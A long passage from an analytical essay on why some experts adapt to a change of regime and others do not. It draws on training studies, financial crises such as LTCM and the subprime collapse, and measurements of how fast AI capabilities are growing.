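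Controlled training studies are better evidence of cause. Bell and Kozlowski (2008) let some trainees explore a computer simulation without guidance and gave others step-by-step instructions. The explorers did better when the task became harder. The review puts this effect at 1.27 standard deviations, which would be very large. But the test statistic it quotes, from a study of about 350 people, implies an effect of roughly a third of a standard deviation, which is still a useful gain from a change in instructions.

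Two studies with experienced firefighters come closer to professional expertise. Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006) had about sixty people study accounts of fires in which the officer in charge either made mistakes or did not. Those who had studied the mistakes were about 0.7 of a standard deviation better at spotting errors in a new emergency and proposing workable solutions.

Neal and colleagues (2006) got mixed results from training that sounds similar. They alerted trainees to exceptions to the usual rules of fire behaviour, then tested about ninety people on unusual cases. Those who had learned the exceptions did better on cases that shared features with the training cases, but worse on unusual cases with no familiar features. The researchers suggest that the trained group looked for the warning signs they had learned, while the others had to think about how the new case differed. The chess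 specialists who rejected a sound plan because a bishop stood on the wrong square made much the same mistake, because they had also applied a learned exception too widely.

Varied training can therefore become another routine, because learning a list of exceptions prepares people only for those exceptions, and a change of regime will usually not be among them. The two firefighter studies may differ because the accounts of mistakes linked each error to the knowledge it violated, whereas the exception training taught people which signs to look for. Bohle Carbonell and colleagues similarly conclude that errors in general seem to help when trainees can connect them to an understanding of the field. In a combat simulation without that connection, encouraging trainees to make errors had no clear effect.

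In their review, they also warn about conventional teaching. Rayne and colleagues (2006) gave the same active course to 106 students, from high school to the third year of university, and tested them on a problem they had not discussed in class. Students with more prior knowledge improved less. The researchers attributed this to years of drill, which had taught the older students to recognise a type of problem and apply one method. Some of these students may also have had less room to improve.

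### Knowing when to leave a habit

Understanding and variety are of little use to experts who do not draw on them because the habitual answer comes first. Laureiro-Martínez and Brusoni (2021), in *Cognitive flexibility and adaptive decision-making*, a laboratory study of expert decision makers, locate the difference at this point. They define cognitive flexibility as the ability to tell when to rely on habit and when to explore. Managers who have it can switch from a fast mode of deciding, based on habit, to a slower and more deliberate one. They reflect on the situation and draw on different viewpoints, which makes them more likely to overcome inertia. (Despite the name, this is a different idea from Spiro's theory, which concerns how people organise what they know.)

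On this account, adaptive experts still rely on habits, and their skill is in switching between habit and deliberation. Managers who deliberated over everything would be slow in a stable regime and would waste effort on every noisy result. Flexible managers should therefore have no advantage until the regime changes, which would make them hard to identify in advance.

In a study reviewed by Bohle Carbonell and colleagues, Griffin and Hesketh (2003) tested how readily employees of a multinational computing company and a large public service organisation drop an old way of solving problems when it stops working. The scores bore no clear relation to how adaptive their supervisors considered them. The researchers pointed out that the employees' scores differed little, which would hide a real link. The supervisors may also have been judging something else, such as how well a person coped with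 stress.

Deliberation also does not always make experts adaptive. The chess players who missed the three-move mate had been searching for it deliberately, with no time limit. A slow search can consider the same moves as a fast one. Other people's viewpoints, which Laureiro-Martínez and Brusoni emphasize, may matter more here than slowing down, since a colleague who has not seen the smothered mate will look at different squares.

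Experts may also have reasons not to switch. Trinh (2019), in *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, notes that theories of rigid thinking explain why experts are less flexible than novices, but not why experts at the same level differ. She argues that people with a reputation for being right feel pressure to keep performing well, so they avoid risks and new methods. In her small sample of healthcare professionals, this concern with performance partly explained why some experts were inflexible. Among those who reported more humility, meaning an accurate view of their own limits, others saw the people with more expertise as more flexible. The data do not show that humility causes flexibility, and colleagues may well describe modest people as flexible because they like working with them. But the result fits Hatano and Inagaki's suggestion that people keep to the safe version of a procedure when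 a reward depends on it.

### Is adaptive expertise a separate kind?

Paul Ward and colleagues (2018) think the distinction between routine and adaptive expertise is misplaced. They call adaptive skill the "conditio sine qua non" of expertise, the condition without which there is none. Britain's Ministry of Defence funded the work because soldiers may face conflicts unlike those they trained for. According to Whole School SEND, Ward and colleagues built a database of 140 publications and found that most of the evidence concerned the transfer of knowledge, not adaptive skill as such. Robert Hoffman, one of those colleagues, had argued in 1998 that expertise is adaptive by default. On this view, someone who can only repeat a procedure, however practised, is not an expert.

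Bohle Carbonell and Dailey-Hebert call the usual contrast between routine and adaptive expertise an oversimplification, because every complex job mixes the two. Programmers set up folders the same way for every project but must adapt their methods to each project's goal. The mix varies by field, with more routine in classical music and less in journalism. Adaptive expertise builds on routine expertise, because people can attend to a change in their surroundings only if the ordinary parts of their work need little attention.

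Part of the question of what makes some experts adaptive is a dispute about the meaning of "expert". If experts are adaptive by definition, then an abacus master who calculates faster than anyone else but cannot explain carrying is not an expert, which is an odd conclusion. The definition also doesn't help an employer find out which of two accomplished people will cope if the work changes.

We can test whether adaptiveness is separate from expertise by comparing people who perform equally well under familiar conditions. If adaptiveness simply comes with more expertise, most of the difference between them when conditions change should disappear, whereas a large, lasting difference should remain if it is separate. Schliemann and Acioly (1989) came close to this comparison with Brazilian bookmakers, who all used similar procedures for ordinary bets. Those with more schooling were better at working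 out methods for unusual ones. This favours a separate ability, though the study was correlational and schooling comes with other advantages. The chess results favour the view that adaptiveness comes with expertise, because the strongest players were the least easily trapped. The restaurant study doesn't settle the question, because consultants and managers do different jobs and the study did not match them on ordinary performance.

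Most of the literature cannot be used to settle this question either, because much of it does not study experts. Bohle Carbonell and colleagues note that researchers in this tradition do not select participants for a record of superior performance. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, 15 were designed to measure "adaptive performance", a broader concept from research on work, and only five measured adaptive expertise by that name. Knowledge predicted adaptation fairly well in two simulations, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46, and skill at drawing analogies predicted it in another, with a correlation of 0.60. But in these studies the "new" situation was only a harder version of a task that people had just learned.

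The dispute has consequences for training. The six principles that Ward and colleagues recommend include focusing on the hardest and rarest cases, setting exercises just beyond what people find comfortable, and giving feedback that challenges rigid thinking. If adaptiveness grows with expertise, more difficult practice should produce it. But the exception training for firefighters suggests that rare cases can also narrow what people look for, so the way trainers use them would matter a good deal.

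### Measuring adaptiveness before conditions change

Before the environment changes, an employer would want to know which experts are adaptive. Past results from a stable regime do not show this, so researchers have mostly tried questionnaires, ratings by supervisors or colleagues, and unfamiliar test problems.

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to measure adaptive expertise. A 2016 questionnaire by Bohle Carbonell and colleagues asks how far people believe that knowledge in their field can change, and how far they can change their own knowledge and skills. Experience and task variety were both associated with the belief that knowledge changes, but only variety was associated with the reported ability to change one's own knowledge and skills. This fits cognitive flexibility theory and suggests that years of service alone are a bad proxy for adaptive expertise. But the answers are self-reports,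 and people who have never faced a structural break have little to base them on.

Two studies that use the best-known rating instrument may be measuring different things. Definitions of the eight kinds of behaviour it covers have been published but its questions have not, so each team writes its own questions and chooses which kinds of behaviour to include.

Timing may matter even more. In Griffin and Hesketh's study, openness to experience, enjoyment of change and confidence in handling change all correlated with adaptiveness in one organisation (0.28 to 0.38) but not in the other. Employees had been at the first for about seven months and at the second for more than five years. Griffin and Hesketh suggest that these traits matter only while people are still settling in. If so, a company that tested a questionnaire on these traits against the performance of settled staff would find that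 it predicted nothing, and might discard a test that would have worked after a change. However, the two organisations differed in other ways, and general openness showed no clear link to adaptiveness in most of the other studies in the review.

Tests of preparation for future learning look more promising, because they sample the behaviour directly. An employer could give experienced staff an unfamiliar problem from their own field, a few sources and some feedback, and record how quickly they improve. The problem would have to be new to all of them, and the employer would have to check that the ranking holds across several problems. Otherwise the test might only show who happened to know something relevant.

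Even a careful test of this kind would leave out the main difficulty, which is noticing that a familiar subject has changed. Test-takers know that the problem is new, but experts in a change of regime have to notice it themselves, and someone who learns new subjects quickly may still be slow to do so. To find out whether the scores predict who adapts, researchers would have to test experts in a stable period, wait for a structural break in their field, and see who recovered. None of the measures that Bohle Carbonell and colleagues list compares a professional's work before and after a lasting change of regime.

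## Financial crises in which experience misled or protected

Financial crises provide some of the before-and-after comparisons that tests of adaptiveness lack. Bankers and fund managers leave records of what they bought during a boom and what they lost when it ended, and a crisis hits thousands of them at once. Two popular accounts based on these records contradict each other. In one, veterans make the biggest mistakes because they know too well how markets used to behave, while in the other, newcomers lose the most because they have never seen prices fall.

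### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) is the usual example of experience misleading experts. It was an American hedge fund, a private investment fund for institutions and wealthy people. The bond trader John Meriwether started it in 1994 with partners including Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. The Congressional Research Service, in *Systemic Risk and the Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999), credited the fund's strategy to Nobel-winning economists and famous Wall Street traders.

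LTCM looked for pairs of nearly identical assets with slightly different prices. The newest thirty-year US government bond, for example, usually costs a little more than one issued a few months before, because investors can resell it more easily. When the government issues the next bond, this advantage disappears and the two prices move closer. The fund bought the older bond and sold the newer one short, meaning it borrowed and sold the bond, then bought it back later to return it. It profited if the gap closed, whether interest rates in general rose or fell. The partners placed similar bets on the bonds of different European governments, on linked pairs of shares, and on the gap between the interest rates that governments and banks paid.

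They relied on two historical patterns. Unusually wide gaps tended to narrow again, and gaps in unrelated markets seldom widened at the same time, so a loss on one trade would probably come with gains on others.

Such gaps are small, so LTCM had to borrow heavily to earn much from them. Suppose the yields of the two bonds differ by 0.1 percentage points. The price of a thirty-year bond moves by roughly 14% for each percentage point change in yield, so when the gap closes the fund earns about $1.40 on every $100 of bonds. An investor who put up the full $100 would earn 1.4%, but one who put up $4 and borrowed the rest would earn 35%. Borrowing multiplies losses in the same way. If the gap widens by 0.3 points, the fund loses $4.20, which is more than the $4 it put in.

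According to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*, LTCM had about $4.8 billion of its own capital at the start of 1998. It held roughly $125 billion of assets, about 26 times its capital, as well as derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion.

On 17 August 1998 the Russian government devalued the rouble and defaulted on part of its debt. Only a small part of LTCM's money was in Russia, but investors all over the world then sold whatever seemed risky or hard to resell and bought the safest, most easily traded bonds. In many markets LTCM owned the riskier or less easily traded asset and had sold the safer one short, so most of the price gaps it had bet on widened together. The second relation the partners had relied on, the independence of their trades, had failed. Three independent trades that each have a 5% chance of a large loss in a given month will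 all lose together about once in 8,000 months. If a single event can hurt all three, that may happen closer to once in 20 months.

The fund lost about $550 million on 21 August alone and $1.8 billion over the month, which left it with $2.3 billion. Its assets had hardly shrunk, so its leverage had doubled to more than 50 to 1 without any new borrowing. Selling would have moved prices further against it, partly because banks and other funds had copied its positions and were trying to sell too. By the fourth week of September, about $600 million remained. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York then brought together 14 banks, which put in $3.6 billion and took over 90% of the fund. James Leach, who chaired a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the affair, called the intervention extraordinary and said the fund could not have stayed solvent without it.

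It is less clear that this was a change of regime. Many of the gaps narrowed again afterwards, and the banks recovered their money with a modest profit and wound up the fund by early 2000. The crisis was more like the river forecaster's jam of fallen trees than the dam, but LTCM had too little capital for its size to wait for the gaps to narrow. An expert who borrows this much has to be right about rare cases as well as lasting changes. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), named excessive leverage as the main policy issue. Congress's auditors, in their 1999 report *Long-Term Capital Management*, partly blamed the banks and brokers that dealt with the fund, whose weak control of credit risk had let it grow so large.

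### When many funds hold the same trades

On 7, 8 and 9 August 2007, many hedge funds that choose shares by computer lost far more than was plausible under their models. These funds bought shares that looked cheap by past patterns and sold short an equal value of shares that looked expensive, so a general rise or fall in the market should have made little difference to them. At first, the market as a whole showed no unusual movement. Much of the loss reversed on 10 August.

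In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo tried to explain the funds' losses. They could not see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple rule of the same general type, which each day buys the shares that did worst the day before and sells short the ones that did best. The rule also lost heavily on those three days and recovered on the fourth. They argue that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage securities. This selling lowered the prices of shares that other funds also owned, and buying back shorted shares raised the prices of shares that other funds had also shorted. Those funds then lost money and had to sell in turn. The rule's profits had also been shrinking for years, which gave funds a reason to borrow more to keep up their returns.

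The explanation is an inference from prices, but the rebound supports it. News about the companies themselves would hardly have reversed within days.

A trading rule can stop working because people follow it, whereas a river does not respond to forecasts. The funds had learned partly from records of years when far less money depended on the same patterns. A manager might have known that history thoroughly and still missed the danger, which lay in what other firms owned. LTCM faced a milder version of this problem with its imitators.

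### Analysts and the fall in house prices

The mortgage crisis of 2007–2008 is the clearest change of regime among these cases, because American house prices fell for years across most of the country. Banks had bundled home loans into securities that paid investors from the borrowers' repayments. Many of these loans were subprime, or made to people with poor credit records, who could often keep up their payments only by refinancing or selling a house that had risen in value.

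*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert, Sherlund and colleagues, 2008) examined what Wall Street analysts wrote during the boom. It found that they understood fairly well how falling house prices would affect defaults but thought a fall very unlikely, which differs from the common account that Wall Street did not understand what it was selling. In August 2005, for example, analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated losses on subprime loans under several scenarios. They expected losses of around 6% if house prices kept rising by about 5% a year, and around 17% if prices fell by 5% a year for three years. They called the second scenario a meltdown and gave it a 5% chance.

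An expert here can have a wrong model, which predicts the wrong consequences for a given change, or a wrong probability, which gives the right consequences too little weight. The analysts would have had a wrong model if they had predicted 6% losses even with falling prices. To see the effect of a wrong probability, suppose only the two scenarios above were possible. With a 5% chance of a meltdown, the average expected loss is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 17, or about 6.6%. With a 50% chance, it is 11.5%, which would have made many of these securities unattractive. An expert could reach the higher figure without learning anything new about borrowers.

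*Who Neglects Risk?* (Chernenko, Hanson and Sunderam, 2015) cites the same study as finding that most analysts thought a sizable nationwide fall in house prices was nearly impossible, although prices had risen by almost 75% over the previous decade. Under the updating rule for a possible change, anyone who starts with a probability close to zero needs a great deal of evidence to raise it much. Joseph Cassano, who was involved with the insurer AIG's business in mortgage-related contracts, told investors in August 2007 that he could not picture any reasonable scenario in which the business would lose a dollar.

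The Lehman analysts' worst case was also too mild. It was a 5% fall in house prices each year for three years, or about 14% in total. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) puts the actual fall at more than 30% across twenty metropolitan areas by 2011. The analysts were right about the direction of the effect, but wrong about the range of scenarios as well as the probabilities.

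This case is awkward for the theory of adaptive expertise. Hatano and Inagaki's adaptive expert has a mental model that predicts what would happen under unfamiliar conditions, and the analysts had one. They could work out what would happen if prices fell, but they thought a fall unlikely, and their understanding gave them little help in judging how likely it was.

LTCM's partners knew that a price gap could widen. Their error was mostly in how they expected their trades to behave together in a panic.

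### Bankers' own houses

Analysts may write what suits their employers, so their reports are uncertain evidence of what they believed. Cheng and his colleagues instead studied the homes that people in the mortgage business bought and sold for themselves, because a bonus might tempt a banker to sell a bad security but gives him no reason to overpay for a house. They took 400 people, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendee list of a large securitisation conference in Las Vegas in early 2006. They then used public records to trace every home these people bought or sold between 2000 and 2010, and did the same for 400 analysts who covered large companies outside house-building and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law.

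The mortgage bankers' own housing decisions suggest that they did not see the crash coming, since they neither sold homes before 2007 nor avoided buying more. In 2005 they bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the company analysts and 8 among the lawyers. The gap with the analysts was wider in southern California, where prices rose and fell most, than around New York, though the Californian comparison covers only 52 people. Over the whole decade the mortgage bankers' housing returns were about 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts', after adjustment for age. About 2.7 points of this came from their trading, and the rest mainly from the homes they already owned in 2000. Their trading also did worse than the lawyers', but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

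Employees of firms that created and sold mortgage securities, the people closest to the product, did about 6 points worse in their housing trades than employees of firms that bought them. Employees of the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did worse than employees of the firms that held up best.

These results make it hard to believe that the average mortgage banker foresaw the crash, but they are weaker evidence that knowledge of mortgages made people more optimistic. The mortgage bankers' lead over the analysts in second homes and larger houses was almost as big in 2002, before the researchers' bubble period, so part of it may reflect tastes or finances unrelated to the boom. Their incomes at the time of purchase also rose more between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, by about 37% against 16% for the analysts. Cheng and his colleagues reply that anyone who foresaw a crash would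 have known their bonuses would not last and bought more modestly relative to income. They found no sign of this, and the mortgage bankers sold many of the homes they had bought in the boom soon after it ended.

The study compared people by field of expertise and did not record how long they had worked in the business, so it cannot show whether mortgage veterans were more or less optimistic than newcomers.

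### Financial experts on bank boards

After the crisis, many reformers argued that banks had taken too much risk because their directors did not understand finance. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010) tested this in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, using American banks with more than $1 billion in assets. On average, only about a quarter of a board's independent directors, those from outside the bank's management, were financial experts, and more than a fifth of the banks had no independent director with financial expertise.

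Over 2007 and 2008 the average bank's shares fell by 40%, and those of a bank with one standard deviation more expertise on its board fell by about 5 percentage points more. After controlling for property lending and funding sources, the link disappeared in the full sample but remained among the larger half of banks. In 2006, before the crisis, banks with more experts on their boards earned better returns for shareholders and had more volatile share prices. Among large banks, those with more experts also held less capital against losses.

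The label "financial expert" covers anyone with a job in a financial firm, the finance directors and accountants of other companies, professors of finance or business, and professional investors. About a third of the experts held finance jobs outside the financial industry, and only 12% were commercial bankers. Many directors who counted as experts may therefore never have managed a bank's loans through a bad year.

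Minton and her colleagues report that a study by Fernandes and Fich, which instead measured directors' average years of banking experience, found very different results from their own. They attribute the difference to the banks studied, the control variables and the definition of expertise. If the definition is the reason, a director's title and years of banking may have opposite effects on how a bank fares, and a reform that requires only the title could make banks riskier.

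### Fund managers who had seen a crash

Studies of fund managers support the second story, in which newcomers lose the most. In *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, Greenwood and Nagel (2008) followed American share funds through the technology bubble of the late 1990s. They used a manager's age as a stand-in for experience because the data did not contain full careers. They measured how far a fund had bought into the boom by the average price-to-sales ratio of the shares it held, a ratio that was extremely high for technology firms.

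At the end of 1997, fund managers aged 35 or under held slightly fewer technology shares than older managers of the same type of fund. They bought more as prices rose, especially after quarters in which technology shares had done well, and older managers did not do the same. By the peak in March 2000, the estimated price-to-sales ratio of a 25-year-old manager's holdings was more than twice that of a 65-year-old's. The most expensive technology shares had nearly quadrupled in price over the previous two years, and they lost the entire gain over the next two.

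Savers made the effect larger by putting about $30 billion more into the young managers' funds than into comparable funds. Much of this money arrived shortly before the fall. The young managers' share of all the money in the sample rose from about 10% to about 20%.

Chernenko and colleagues used a better measure of experience, the number of years since a person first managed a fund, and studied bond funds during the mortgage boom. They looked at the share of each fund's bond portfolio in two new kinds of security: those backed by subprime and other risky home loans, and collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which repackage other loans and bonds. In 2003 experienced and inexperienced managers both held about 3%. By 2007 the less experienced half held 8.5% and the more experienced half 4.5%. If those securities had then lost half their value, the less experienced managers would have lost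 an average of about 4.3% of their portfolios, and the more experienced about 2.3%.

The table shows the 2007 holdings by years of experience at the end of 2004. The starting years follow from the length of experience, which is the team's average where a team ran the fund.

| Years managing funds by the end of 2004 | Started around | New mortgage securities and CDOs in 2007 (% of bond holdings) |
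|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 2001–2004 | 7.5 |
| 4–8 | 1997–2000 | 8.6 |
| 8–12 | 1993–1996 | 5.0 |
| 12–16 | 1989–1992 | 4.1 |
| 16–20 | 1985–1988 | 3.7 |
| 20–24 | 1981–1984 | 1.1 |

The biggest difference is between managers who started around 1997–2000 and those who started a few years earlier. Using finer cut-off dates, the researchers found that experience made a difference once it reached back six or seven years from the end of 2004. Managers with that much experience were managing money in autumn 1998, when Russia's default and the collapse of LTCM threw the bond market into turmoil.

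### What the experience contained

Among managers who had worked through 1998, those whose own funds suffered large losses or withdrawals that year held much less of the new securities in 2007 than those who came through unharmed. The difference was larger among managers who had been fairly new to the job in 1998. Looking at whole careers, Chernenko and colleagues found that managers bought more of the new securities if they had never had a very bad result or if their worst result was further in the past. Average past returns made no difference. Managers with long careers but no painful loss therefore seem to have behaved much like managers with short careers.

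Differences in relevant experience help to reconcile the studies. Staff in the mortgage securities business had a median age of 45 in 2011, so most were old enough to have been working in 1998. But subprime securities had existed in quantity for only a few years before the crisis and had done well in that time, so a specialist's most relevant experience was only of the boom. Inexperienced fund managers were in a similar position with house prices. Those in areas where local prices had risen fastest held more of the new securities than other managers, while local prices did not affect the holdings of experienced managers.

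LTCM's partners fit the pattern less neatly, because Meriwether and several others had traded bonds at Salomon Brothers during the stock market crash of 1987. They had seen price gaps widen in a panic and then close again, an experience that encourages traders to hold a losing position or even add to it. Bond managers who came through the 1998 turmoil unharmed may have drawn a similar conclusion.

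Fund managers could become cautious without suffering a loss themselves. Among inexperienced managers, those whose firm's other bond funds had done badly in 1998 held less of the new securities in 2007. Perhaps older colleagues had told them about the losses, or the firm had tightened its rules. Managers who had passed the exams for the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification held 2 to 3 percentage points less than others. These substitutes for first-hand experience matter because the managers in an industry change quickly. By 2007, only 31% of the bond managers in the study had managed a fund in 1998.

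Experience of an earlier crash stays useful because credit panics recur, whereas chief executives in the computer industry did worse over their tenure because what they knew about customers and products stopped being true. A manager who remembers 1998 knows that calm markets can turn within weeks, and this was still true in 2007. These managers recognised, or at least allowed for, a regime they had met before, so they did not have to invent a response to a new one. Their record therefore favours the theory that experts become adaptable through varied cases, but it gives little idea of how they would do in a regime that nobody had seen.

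Cognitive entrenchment could produce the same result. An experienced manager who distrusted anything new would have avoided technology shares in 1999 and subprime securities in 2007, and would have looked wise afterwards. The holdings are consistent with this, since experienced bond managers held about as much of the older kinds of securitised loan as anyone else and avoided mainly the new kinds. But a general distrust of novelty doesn't explain why the outcome of 1998 mattered, unless losses make people distrustful.

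The newcomers also reacted faster when conditions turned. Between the peak and the end of the crisis, inexperienced managers' holdings of the new securities fell from 8.5% to 3.5%, while experienced managers' holdings fell from 4.5% to 3.5%. Some of the decline came from write-downs as borrowers defaulted, but the inexperienced managers also sold more, even after Chernenko and colleagues allowed for withdrawals from their funds. Young managers were quicker to sell in the technology crash as well. Both groups of newcomers responded strongly to recent events, which hurt them in a boom that was about to end but would help them after a lasting change.

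### Incentives, risk appetite and luck

In all of these studies, people may have behaved differently for reasons unrelated to what they had learned. Some faced different incentives. A bank's shareholders keep the gains from a successful gamble, but deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue shift part of the losses to others. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, $94 from depositors and $6 from shareholders, and can make a bet that gains or loses $10 with equal chances. The bet's average gain is zero, but the shareholders either gain $10 or lose their $6, so their average gain is $2.

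A director who understood this and worked for the shareholders might knowingly approve the bet. Minton and her colleagues think their results fit this reading, which would mean that experience did not mislead the experts on bank boards. The better returns in 2006 and the lower capital at large banks support this reading. However, banks with more experts had not lent more against property and were no more likely to receive rescue money. The published version, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014), also rules out the possibility that powerful chief executives had picked the experts to approve plans they had already made.

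Incentives are a poor explanation for the mortgage bankers' home purchases, since the bankers bore the losses themselves. In an earlier version of that paper, Cheng and colleagues (2013) concluded that changing how Wall Street pays people might not be enough to prevent the next crisis, but they did not claim that pay was harmless. A lender who gets a bonus for each loan and also believes that prices cannot fall has two reasons to lend carelessly.

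Evidence from bond funds and the technology bubble counts against the idea that inexperienced fund managers took risks to make a name for themselves. Savers did not reward inexperienced bond managers more strongly than experienced ones for good results, and before the crisis the two groups earned similar returns and attracted similar amounts of money. In the technology bubble, career worries should have pushed young managers to hold similar shares to their competitors, because a beginner who loses money alone is easier to dismiss, but they moved away from their competitors and towards technology shares.

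Risk appetite is harder to rule out as an explanation. Perhaps reckless managers lose their jobs and cautious ones last, so that veterans are cautious by selection. Minton and her colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, since banks that take more risk may also be more inclined to appoint financiers to their boards. Among fund managers, selection of this kind would not explain why the two groups held the same 3% in 2003 and diverged only as the boom went on, or why inexperienced managers in areas with slow house price growth behaved like veterans. About three-quarters of the extra securities that inexperienced managers held also had the top credit rating, an odd choice for a manager seeking risk. Yet a bad loss might change how much risk a person will tolerate without changing what they expect to happen. Chernenko and colleagues say they cannot separate these two effects, and data on holdings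 alone could not do so.

Skill does not seem to explain why the veterans held less of the new securities, since managers with good past returns held more of them. In the technology bubble, young managers beat their competitors until March 2000 and then did worse, so the two groups performed about equally over the whole period. The older managers' caution made them miss two years of gains before it helped them. Some hedge funds did better than both groups by holding technology shares as prices rose and selling before they fell.

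Luck affects all of these records. LTCM returned more than 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and its first four years were all profitable. But a strategy with a 10% chance of ruining its investors each year still has a 66% chance of four good years in a row, so four good years are poor evidence that a strategy is safe. The same caution applies to the people who came out well. A bond manager who avoided subprime securities from 2003 because he expected a crash within a year was wrong three times before he was right, and a study that ended in 2006 would have counted him among the losers.

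The studies of bankers' houses, bank boards and bond funds agree on some points, but they also all describe the same crisis. Together with the technology bubble, they cover only two events. If the mortgage boom had ended gently, the veterans of 1998 might have seemed too cautious because of that earlier experience.

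## Whether rapid AI progress is a change of regime

The bond managers who held back from subprime securities in 2007 had lived through a similar panic in 1998. People who judge AI systems have no earlier episode to draw on, because the systems of three years ago will not return. Their experience can mislead them in any of the five ways that a change can mislead a river forecaster. Their cue is whatever they judge by, such as how well the last system they tried did a task. The outcome is what a new system can do, and the action is choosing which tasks to hand over and how closely to check the results.

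Whether rapid AI progress counts as a change of regime depends on what a person has learned. Someone who has learned what AI systems can do must relearn it every few months. The rule people had learned for how fast these systems improve stopped working around 2024. Its replacement worked for about two years and may now be failing too.

### The usual level

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, times skilled people on software tasks, gives AI systems the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how success falls as the tasks get longer. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In METR's early figures, which Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of about two seconds and GPT-4 (March 2023) about five minutes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025,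 reached 56 minutes.

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The growth over any interval follows from the doubling time:

growth = 2^(days passed ÷ doubling time)

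The table shows how far an impression of an AI system falls behind. The first column of results uses a doubling time of 207 days, close to METR's original seven months.

| Age of the impression | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 3.4 times | 7 times | 17 times |

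Suppose a manager finds that a system can do one-hour tasks about half the time, and makes it a rule never to assign longer ones. A year later, a new system can do tasks of somewhere between 3.4 and 17 hours about half the time. The forecaster whose river rose by a metre when builders put in a weir could fix her rule by adding a metre. A single correction won't fix the manager's rule, because its error keeps growing.

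A steady exponential is a single regime for a colleague who remembers the doubling time, so she has nothing to relearn. The manager may have used the same systems for the same number of hours, but his impression keeps going out of date because he remembers a level of capability instead of its rate of growth.

She still has to work out the right doubling time, and a single new measurement is little help. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In that time, the horizon would grow from 56 minutes to about 140 at the slowest of the three rates, about 240 at the middle one and about 470 at the fastest. METR's early estimate was 289 minutes, with a plausible range of 109 to 1,225, so all three predictions fit. The measurement is weak evidence, like a ball drawn from one of the 60/40 urns in the urn experiments.

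METR's tasks then became too short for the newest systems. If a system completes nearly every task in the set, the length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the longest tasks, and METR has to estimate that length by extrapolation. The January update had raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in its February progress report METR (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated. In March METR (2026) wrote that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The website Globaia puts the longest horizon in April 2026 at about 17 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR publishes new measurements on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it says it may skip some releases.

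### The rate of change

Epoch's Capabilities Index is broader, combining results on more than fifty benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score for each system. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) fixed at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

To find out whether progress had sped up, Epoch fitted a line that could bend once to the 17 systems that had set a new record, out of 149 from December 2021 to December 2025. The line is the growth model from the task-change experiments without the sudden drop. Of the 5,000 dates Epoch tried for the bend, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it.

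A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch also used two standard measures that penalise extra flexibility. Both favoured the bend, the first by about 13 to 1 and the second by about 6 to 1. When Epoch randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, the first measure favoured the bend in 90% of the samples and the second in about 80%.

The evidence for a faster pace is therefore good, but the date of the change is uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024, and its interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But the first of these came out in September 2024, after the interval ends. The pattern of record scores may explain the mismatch. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and almost a year later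 the best score was still 126.6. It then rose by ten points between May and December 2024, when OpenAI released the reasoning model o1. Epoch's line can bend but cannot jump, so a lull followed by a jump may have moved the bend to an earlier date.

In another analysis, Epoch AI compared several kinds of curve on four measures of capability. Three of the measures, including the index and the time horizon, showed a speed-up. The best model for those three was two independent straight lines, which can jump as well as change slope. Epoch AI did not test its April 2024 bend against smooth exponential growth. It acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than a method with one breakpoint assumes.

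Since September 2024 the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, while the best models without extended reasoning have gained 6. To someone who tracks the rate, this looks like one structural break followed by a new regime. She could hardly have noticed the break at once, because six months later the old and new trends were only about 3.6 points apart, less than the uncertainty in Epoch's estimates for most systems of that year.

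A second speed-up may have begun in October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks that METR staff spent at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. On Anthropic's version of the index, its systems gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate of the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one as 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

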